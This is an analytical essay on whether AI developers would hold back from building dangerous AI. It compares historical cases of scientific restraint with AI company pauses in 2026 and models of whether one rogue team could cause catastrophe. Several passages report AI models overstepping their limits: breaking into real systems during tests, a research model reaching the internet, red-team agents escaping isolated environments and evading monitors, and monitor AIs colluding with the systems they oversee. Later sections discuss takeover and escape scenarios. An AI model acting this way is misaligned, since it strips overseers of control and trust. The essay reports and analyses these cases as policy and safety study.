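- *Mirror Life* (2025) lists two articles in *Nature* about whether to stop or restrict research on mirror molecules, ahead of meetings in Manchester and the United States on where to draw the line.
- Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, as steps towards government action.
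- In March 2026 the scientific advisory board of the United Nations warned that the ability to create mirror life was growing, as BBC Science Focus reports. According to ECOticias, the board also called for a global forum to agree on limits, and there is still no widely accepted way to turn scientific agreement into a ban.
- In an article from autumn 2026, The Straits Times was still calling for global rules and for checks on orders of synthetic genetic material.

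### When restraint held

| Case | Groups able to do the work | Could others see a breach? | Reward for going ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Two or three | Yes, once published | Credit and research money | Failed within about two months |
| American fission papers, 1940 | A handful | Yes, before printing | Credit, which authors could claim later | Held |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Dozens | Partly | Credit for early results | Held for about seven months |
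| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | A few dozen | Partly | Credit and research money | Held for about a year, but started late |
| Edited babies, 2018 | Probably hundreds | Not until the announcement | Fame | Broken |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Unclear | Apparently small | Untested |

Szilard's 1939 plan failed even though only two or three groups were capable of the work, while dozens of groups kept the pause on recombinant DNA. Six cases are too few to measure how the number of groups affects restraint, but they show that it also matters who asks for it and for how long. Berg was a leader in the field, and the pause he asked for applied to his own work. Weart thinks the French might have found Szilard's plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

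A prestigious scientist can also break a taboo. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, discusses three technologies that people held back from despite large potential benefits. One is geoengineering, cooling the planet artificially, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Climate scientists and activists had discouraged research on it, but the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years of a 2006 paper by the influential scientist Paul Crutzen.

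Seeing dangerous work helps only if somebody can still act on it. By the time everyone could see Joliot-Curie's paper, it was too late, but Breit's committee saw papers before they were printed. Governments can also break rules in secret, and Korzekwa's best example is the Soviet Union's biological weapons research. Secret violations could be hard to detect in AI because, as he points out, a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

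Small rewards make restraint easier, and they may explain more of these successes than good character does. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. But the benefits would be spread across the world, so it isn't clear that any one country or company was strongly tempted. In his view, this uncertainty about who would benefit is the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show real resistance to temptation. He expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than that of geoengineering or nuclear power.

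Professional sanctions can be powerful. Korzekwa's other cases are nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He imagines that a drug company that infected volunteers with covid in defiance of regulators would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. Regulators are also cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful, but rarely for blocking something useful. But sanctions vary by country, and He Jiankui's prison sentence came after the babies were born. If the first breach could be catastrophic, punishment helps only by deterring people in advance, and it won't deter a team that expects to be thanked.

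AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop an existing one from spreading. Mirror life has not been created yet, so it is still the easier case. AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it, which Korzekwa thinks may make it too late to put the whole subject off limits.

### Overlooked restraint

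Famous cases probably make restraint look rarer than it is. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they abandoned. His examples include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb Edward Teller proposed that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

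This is a good reason to reject the claim that people always build whatever they can. But a technology can go unbuilt without anyone having held back because of the danger. Some of Maas's examples involve cost, bureaucratic infighting or inventors who didn't see an opportunity, and he acknowledges that the motives are often hard to separate. Secret violations are also easy to overlook, so the public record can make restraint look more common than it is.

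Whether the nuclear record counts as a success depends on the goal. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Ten states built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, which later dismantled them. On these figures, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the programmes ended without a bomb. That record is impressive if the goal is to limit the number of nuclear powers, but it would be a complete failure if safety had required every programme to stop.

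Maas thinks restraint has been more common than people expected at the time, but he is not optimistic about AI. Past projects were easier to abandon when they took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

### Survivable breaches

The other objection is harder to answer. Partial restraint was enough in most of these cases because people could survive a breach. Korzekwa notes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with how much people built, so someone worried about nuclear waste would consider two power stations about twice as bad as one. If a single AI could endanger the whole world, he says, restraint as successful as that over nuclear power would not be enough.

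Even the unbroken pauses provide little evidence of the reliability needed in that case. Suppose forty flu laboratories each had a 7% chance of breaking the 2012 pause and decided independently. There would still have been about a 5% chance that none of them broke it, so one year without a breach can't rule out a 7% risk per laboratory with much confidence. If ten AI teams had to hold back for a decade, the risk per team would need to be nearer 0.1% a year. Establishing that level of reliability with the same confidence would take about 3,000 laboratory-years without a breach, and more if the laboratories tended to decide alike.

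People might be more careful when they know that one breach could kill everyone, including themselves. The mirror life scientists' reversal supports this, and of these cases it is the strongest evidence that AI teams would refrain if they shared a clear view of the danger. But mirror life had few expected benefits, and the scientists came to see its danger years before any laboratory could create it.

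## How have AI developers behaved when restraint was costly?

The scientists who warned against mirror life had little to lose by giving it up. AI developers have investors to satisfy and rivals a few months behind them, so their record is better evidence of whether capable teams refrain when they have a lot to lose.

The evidence is still indirect, because none of the leading developers has said that it can build an unfriendly AI. Companies have promised to stop in future, held back particular models for a while, and offered to slow down if their rivals would. A company that pauses alone gives something up immediately, whereas a promise requires no sacrifice on the day it is made, and an offer to slow down requires none unless rivals accept.

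### Promises to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would take one team out of the race, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing in late 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive was warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors.

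In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers, and it asked governments to impose one if the developers did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory stopped and no government ordered a pause. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, so for a time it may have been doing what the institute asked without giving anything up.

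In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the proposal made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He says models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about later dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but legislators could also have used the time to write rules that still did not exist in 2026, when Amodei was asking Congress for them.

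Anthropic's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It committed the company to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The new policy relies partly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets itself public goals for security and alignment.

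A company that promises to pause only when it is well ahead is free to continue when a rival is close behind, the situation in which the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors predicts the least caution. Anthropic's change is understandable, since a careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. But that was just as true when Anthropic made its original promise, which lasted less than two and a half years.

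On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both made promises that come closer to refraining. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI's leaders said they would rather give up superintelligence than create it at the expense of human control, according to the Chinese edition of a UA.News analysis, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

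The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would discover it was wrong, or why it would then stop. A mistaken team could also promise to stop and never think the time had come.

### Pauses taken alone

From August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work that no government had ordered them to stop.

| Developer | What it held back | How long | Trigger | What followed |
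|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for some large runs | The Hugging Face attack and a model's hacking ability | Large run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Its models had broken into real computer systems | Testing resumed under new rules |
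| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model overstepped its authority in tests | October release abandoned |
| Anthropic, November | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | Start moved to January |

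On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI calls a model critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company's safety framework then required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, so in this case an earlier promise did affect what a developer did. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered the information about the delay.

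OpenAI also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks to make its research systems more secure. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), smaller projects resumed first under stricter controls, and the company restarted a large training run on 28 August while still holding back some experimental runs. It began releasing Astra six days later.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described a pause at the company. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during tests, and the UK AI Security Institute had reported another case from its own testing. Anthropic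 was also moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

OpenAI's second pause began 23 days after it had restarted the large run. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, so OpenAI had been wrong in at least one respect when it judged its systems secure enough to resume. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had repaired these weaknesses, and that the agents had found no easy route to the internet that would have let them hide from its monitors.

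In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other problems, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It is therefore easier for outsiders to confirm that OpenAI had problems to fix than that it waited long enough before resuming training.

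OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest either company came to giving up a model. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. But OpenAI had already built the model, so the company could still use it internally or release it later, and a thief could copy it.

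Anthropic's November delay was the only one of these pauses that did not follow an incident or an alarming test. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, so that it could better protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than a hundred others. The company said it would delay again if it was not satisfied by January. The delay is better evidence of foresight than a pause after an accident, though the summer's accidents may well have prompted it.

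### How much did the pauses cost?

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also describes the September pause as a real competitive setback.

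An earlier delay may have been the year's longest. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. The source is *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog that is otherwise very sceptical of Anthropic.

The blogger mainly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. The company decides when its own security is good enough, and it kept releasing products on schedule. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It had also mentioned the delay to investors in October, in a filing before the share sale. The blogger concedes that the filing makes the delay more believable, because a false statement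 there would carry legal risk.

Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expected them to make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time. But Anthropic was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, so it could lose sales as well as research time.

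Slowing down may also have commercial advantages. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that it suits the laboratories because each new generation of models costs far more than the last, and investors can see a path to profit more easily if spending slows. A training pause can also free computers for paying customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. These advantages don't show that the companies paused for money, but they make it harder to measure what the companies gave up.

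Investors did not seem to treat Anthropic's delay as a serious loss. The company's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence because index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

Anthropic introduced a further restriction in November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei describes this as a first step towards preventing *full recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

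In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that the 14-day rule is absurdly weak. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop, and says Amodei proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that AI is six generations away from the capabilities he fears. Waits of 14 days per generation would then total 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would total a year to a year and a half. The longer waits could make a real difference to safety research, but only if every leading developer observed them.

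### Offers to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development. The short blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the statement and points out that a company with billions of dollars coming in would keep earning during a pause. Tech Trenches dismissed the statement as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse to pause.

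According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. The report recommends a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries suspend work together and others can verify this.

A pause that requires everyone's agreement is as fragile as universal restraint. An offer to pause if others do can still help, because a company that wants mutual restraint but fears being the only one to stop can make it safely. In the stag hunt, that fear leads both teams to build.

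The petition that employees of AI companies signed in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace the frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing the frontier as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, may build AIs above a specified level of capability. The petition did not ask anyone to pause immediately, so a signatory might want a slowdown now or only want one to be possible later.

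In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the 12th, and he too was careful to say that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they could check whether it was keeping its commitments.
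- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic could take only the first of these steps alone, and it promised to do so. Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and he made the same promise about evaluators. Musk also supported Amodei. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

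They had not agreed on how slow that pace should be. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a source scornful of the idea of slowing down. Pacing allows new models, so a developer could release several and still claim to support pacing.

Even the promise about evaluators was hard to keep in full. Thezvi credits both companies with letting evaluators in but says neither has given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect its intellectual property. This matters for any joint slowdown because Amodei himself considers the evaluators the key to verifying one.

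Some industry leaders rejected a joint slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His position is close to LeCun's, and it too depends on every developer seeing the danger. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman. Nvidia profits from the construction of AI data centres, so a slowdown could reduce its orders.

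Companies that agreed to slow down together might also be breaking the law. Competitors who agree to limit output can be prosecuted as a cartel, even if they do it for safety. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The legal risk gives companies a legitimate reason to wait for government, though they can also use it as an excuse.

### What governments did

Donald Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" the technology.

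The same day, he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement on "super intelligence". It provides for internal controls and outside auditing, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These might help outsiders notice a dangerous project, but they do not limit how quickly a company may develop its models. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It is much easier to agree to report incidents than to stop work, and the reports could warn developers in both countries about the same danger.

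Congress was more receptive to restrictions. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Rep. Lieu's office promoted a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, and that support for new limits was growing by the end of November, with the balance of power in Washington about to shift.

By then Amodei, whose company had just paused voluntarily, was arguing that voluntary measures were not enough. He gave the central argument against relying on them, which is that a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). He wanted the law to make compliance compulsory, as it does for aircraft and medicines.

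Altman and Brockman proposed that developers adopt common limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raise them as safety methods improve. They worried that more careful companies would otherwise lose to rivals that ignored the risks. But they did not say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Do developers stop when they see danger?

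Two close rivals interrupted valuable work during the year, and one of them paused twice within about two months. This is hard to reconcile with the view that competition makes restraint impossible. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the Hugging Face attack changed how the laboratories thought about building larger systems safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anyone who assumed in 2025 that these companies would slow down only if forced to should now think restraint more likely.

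But each company paused so that it could continue more safely. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are large, and safe development is possible. A pause of 11 days or six weeks is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if it had to give up its most valuable project for good. It is also weak evidence of what developers that did not pause would do, and one of them could build unfriendly AI.

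Before each restart, a company must also judge whether it has fixed the problem, while its staff are eager to resume and its rivals may be catching up. OpenAI had to make that judgement twice in five weeks.

The companies also had to notice that something was wrong. Rep. Casar's office published a letter about Anthropic's incidents. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

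This is good evidence that developers learn from one another's accidents, so a warning that stops one may well stop another. It also means Anthropic might have carried on longer if OpenAI had kept quiet. These models did limited damage in the months before anyone noticed, but the makers of a decisive AI might not have that much time.

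## Would one rogue team be enough to cause a catastrophe?

People would still be in danger even if Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped for good, as long as one remaining team could cause a catastrophe by itself. Whether one team could do so depends on how the teams' separate choices combine. Some joint tasks fail as soon as one participant fails, others are hardly affected by one failure, and a few need only one participant to succeed.

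### Dikes, pollution and vaccines

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compared three ways that individual efforts produce a *public good*, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it.

- In a *weakest-link* problem, the smallest contribution sets the result. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, however high the rest of the dike is.
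- In a *summation* problem, the contributions add up. Cutting air pollution works roughly like this, because a factory that refuses to take part adds only its own smoke.
- In a *best-shot* problem, the largest contribution sets the result. *COVID-19 Activities* (2023) gives the development of a vaccine as an example, since one laboratory's success can protect people everywhere even if all the other laboratories fail.

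Suppose four of five people contribute three units each and the fifth contributes nothing. The island then has no protection, pollution falls by 12 units instead of 15, and the vaccine is as good as if all five had contributed.

Hirshleifer found that people come closer to providing enough of a public good in weakest-link problems than in summation problems, and do worst in best-shot problems. In a best-shot problem, such as developing a vaccine, a person who leaves the work to others may still benefit, but in a weakest-link problem, such as maintaining a dike around an island, anyone who leaves a gap gets flooded too. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. If teams understood that any one of them could destroy everyone, themselves included, they would have a similar motive to refrain.

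That motive weakens when participants differ. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's cases to computer security. It finds that when people differ in how hard it is for them to take care, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it especially hard. It also makes a summation system more reliable, since someone in the larger group is more likely to be able to do the work easily. Adding identical people doesn't change the reliability of a weakest-link system.

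### Which kind of problem is unfriendly AI?

If a single unfriendly AI could cause a catastrophe, restraint would fail unless every team refrained. If each unfriendly AI could do only limited damage, the danger would depend on how many there were.

The risk depends heavily on how many teams it takes to cause a catastrophe. If ten teams decide independently and each has a 5% chance of going ahead, there is a 40% chance that at least one does, an 8.6% chance that at least two do, and a 1.2% chance that at least three do. A critic who showed that a catastrophe requires two teams to go ahead would therefore cut the estimated risk by more than three-quarters.

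If teams think alike, a catastrophe is less likely when it takes only one defector, but more likely when it takes three. If all ten teams always made the same choice, the chance of at least three defecting would be 5%, compared with 1.2% if they chose independently.

Safety research is partly a best-shot problem and partly a weakest-link problem. One laboratory could discover how to make an AI friendly and publish the method, but every team would still have to use it. Vaccines pose the same difficulty. *COVID-19 Activities* points out that after someone develops a vaccine, countries must still manufacture it and get it to people who can't pay. It adds that polio survives because Afghanistan and Pakistan have not reached sufficient immunity.

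One answer is to "shore up" the weakest participants. Rich countries can pay for vaccination in poor ones, and a careful AI company could give its safety tools and staff to a careless rival. But each rich country would rather another one paid, so success becomes less likely as more countries are able to help, and as more need help. Shoring up also works only on participants who want to do better, so it could help a mistaken team that accepted advice but not a malicious one.

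Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, found a flaw in the island story. A worried islander can build a dike around their own land, including the side that faces the neighbours, and stay dry whatever the neighbours do. This takes more wall than protecting the island jointly. If a square island is split in half between two owners, each needs three side-lengths of wall to protect their own half, instead of two for their share of a joint dike. The owners can share the wall in the middle, so separate protection takes five side-lengths in total and joint protection takes four.

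A single hostile AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe only if people couldn't isolate themselves from it. A hospital can disconnect its machines from the internet, and a country can keep its power grid on separate networks, which would protect them from some attacks. It is much harder for people to protect themselves from an engineered disease, and hardly anyone could escape an AI that took control of most of the world's industry.

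A decisive AI also makes the builder's own calculation a bad guide to what is good for everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two developers who both face ruin if either one's system fails. Suppose launching an AI costs 10 and works 90% of the time, but otherwise each developer loses 100. A developer that counts only its own possible ruin will launch for any prize above about 22. Counting the rival's ruin as well raises the threshold to about 33. At a prize of 25, a rational developer would therefore launch even though doing so leaves the two of them worse off on average. The model doesn't count harm to anyone else.

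### How one AI might be enough

The usual argument that one AI could be decisive starts with a fast takeoff. An AI that is good at AI research designs a better successor, which designs a better one still. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes four months. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, ability would grow without limit within eight months unless it met a physical constraint. If every doubling takes four months, ability grows eightfold in a year. If each one takes longer than the last, progress slows. Doublings can keep getting faster only if research is held back mainly by a shortage of clever researchers. If research also depends on experiments that take weeks on scarce chips, a thousand extra researchers might not speed it up much.

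The AI then multiplies. Running another copy of a model costs far less than training it, so a project that succeeds once can quickly have an enormous number of copies working for it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a single set of tests in July 2026. Copies need chips, so this step assumes that the AI can buy, borrow or steal enough computing power and keep control of it.

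With enough ability and enough copies, the AI may gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, which Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This assumes the AI can turn its advantage in thinking into control over money, factories and weapons before anyone else catches up. But an AI that invents a better way of making chips in an afternoon might still have to wait two years for the factory to be built.

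The last part of the case is that attack is easier than defence. A defender has to protect every system, while an attacker can choose the least protected one. This assumes that the failure of at least one weak point would cause harm worldwide, which is more plausible for infectious disease than for bank accounts.

Even where attacking is cheap, defenders can sometimes win by having more at stake. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the side with the lower ratio of cost to stakes prevails. If a unit of effort costs the attacker 1 and the defender 10, and success is worth 50 to the attacker and 1,000 to the defender, the ratios are 0.02 and 0.01, so the attacker gives up although attacking is ten times cheaper. Humanity's stake in surviving is about as large as a stake can be, but the company that owns the servers may have much less to lose. If a break-in would cost the company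 only 100, its ratio is 0.1, and the attacker keeps going however hard the company tries.

The argument that a single AI could be decisive is stronger if it distinguishes two routes to catastrophe, takeover and destruction. Takeover requires a decisive strategic advantage, but an AI that was weaker than its opponents in every other way could still cause a catastrophe with one successful attack, if its weapon were terrible enough. Today's AIs depend on people for electricity and chips, so an AI with its own goals has a reason to keep people alive until it can replace them, but an AI that a malicious team built as a weapon would not have that reason.

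### Could one team pull far ahead?

In a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a single project was unlikely to take over. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.) Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were investors considering a company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that help to improve one another, keep the best improvements secret, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade anyone that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

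Hanson's test case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, even though it had seemed as well placed as any small group to turn a head start into a large lead over everyone else. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

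Yudkowsky replied that the most important factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which he called recursivity. Engelbart's mouse made his engineers a bit more productive but not more intelligent, whereas an AI that improves AI is improving the system that does the work. Yudkowsky thought that recursivity, along with early gains making later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he did not see why AIs would build on their gains any faster than teams of people with tools.

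Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be large when:

- competitors start with very different resources
- success depends on a few crucial design choices
- each win makes the next one easier.

The best competitor's lead over the second best tends to be small when competitors copy one another, share technical standards, or need inputs from one another. Having more competitors also narrows it. Hanson pointed out that the earliest form of life to succeed seems to have wiped out all its rivals, while farming and industry spread to many groups. He thought the main reason for the difference was that information leaked more easily by then, and he took this as a good sign.

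In some of these respects the AI industry in 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture. Amodei puts the leading American developers only a few months apart, and they hire one another's staff, so ideas can spread between them. But Yudkowsky added that the first AI to seize the poorly defended computers on the internet could upset this pattern by defending them against other AIs. Several groups can usually use a good design at once, but a second AI might find no such computers left to take.

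A close race makes it less likely that one team could dominate the others, but it also means that many teams become able to build unfriendly AI at about the same time, and any of them could defect. If one act of destruction is enough to cause a catastrophe, several evenly matched teams could be more dangerous than one that is far ahead.

### Would other AIs contain it?

In a slow takeoff, an unfriendly AI would appear in a world that already had many AIs nearly as capable. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, an internet forum post, argues that there could be time to invest in defensive technology, AIs that protect networks and AIs that oversee other AIs. The majority strategy that Yudkowsky described, in which friendly AIs protect people from a few unfriendly ones, would then have a chance of working.

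Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has stated this hope more precisely as the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, people with equally capable friendly AIs could copy any plan an unfriendly AI could use to gain resources and influence. So if the human side starts with nine-tenths of the world's AI power, it should keep about that share.

The plans may not be equally available to both sides, though. The defenders want people to survive, with clean air, working hospitals and some say in what their own AIs do. An unfriendly AI can threaten all of these because it doesn't need them. Some defenders would also insist that a person approve each step, which is sensible but slow. They could respond faster by letting their AIs act freely, but then they would rely completely on those AIs being friendly. If a government switched off every AI at the first signs of trouble, any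 copy that had already escaped would have no equals left to oppose it.

Greater computing power helps the defenders less if they use most of it for other work. Suppose they have a hundred times as many chips as the rogue team, but 99% of them are answering customers' questions and designing products. If the rogue AI uses all of its chips for the attack, both sides have the same number of chips in the fight. The defenders could move more chips to security once they knew about the attack.

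The defending AIs might also share the attacker's faults. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the idea of using several safety techniques at once, so that a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Three techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they fail in the same circumstances. The paper lists several circumstances that could defeat many techniques together, including a sudden jump in AI ability and collusion, in which an AI that is supposed to monitor others cooperates with them instead.

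### Six months behind

Suppose the rogue team is six months behind the defenders and that everyone's ability doubles every four months. The defenders are then ahead by a factor of

$$2^{6/4}\approx 2.8.$$

How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI ability grows. A team six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A fast takeoff therefore favours whoever is in front, though it is usually counted as a danger. If the leading team is careful, a rogue team six months behind would find it very hard to compete.

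Whether a 2.8-fold gap in ability protects anyone depends partly on what the ability is used for. In a contest over resources, being weaker than the other side matters a great deal. But designing a deadly virus takes a fixed amount of skill, and a rogue AI that lacks that skill today will have it later. For dangers of this kind, the lead gives defenders six months' warning. Their own AIs reach the dangerous level first, so they can find out what an attacker will soon be able to do and prepare vaccines or repair software. The work is finished only when the repairs have reached even the slowest hospital or power company.

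The other difficulty is that the attacker can keep trying. The table compares two guesses about a single attack, that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its ability or to the cube of its ability, which makes a modest lead count for much more. The last column assumes that after half of all failed attacks, the defenders find the attacker and stop it for good.

| | One attack succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds, if nobody reacts | One succeeds before a failure exposes the attacker |
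|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 50% | 99.9% | 67% |
| Gap of 2.8, chances proportional to ability | 26% | 95% | 41% |
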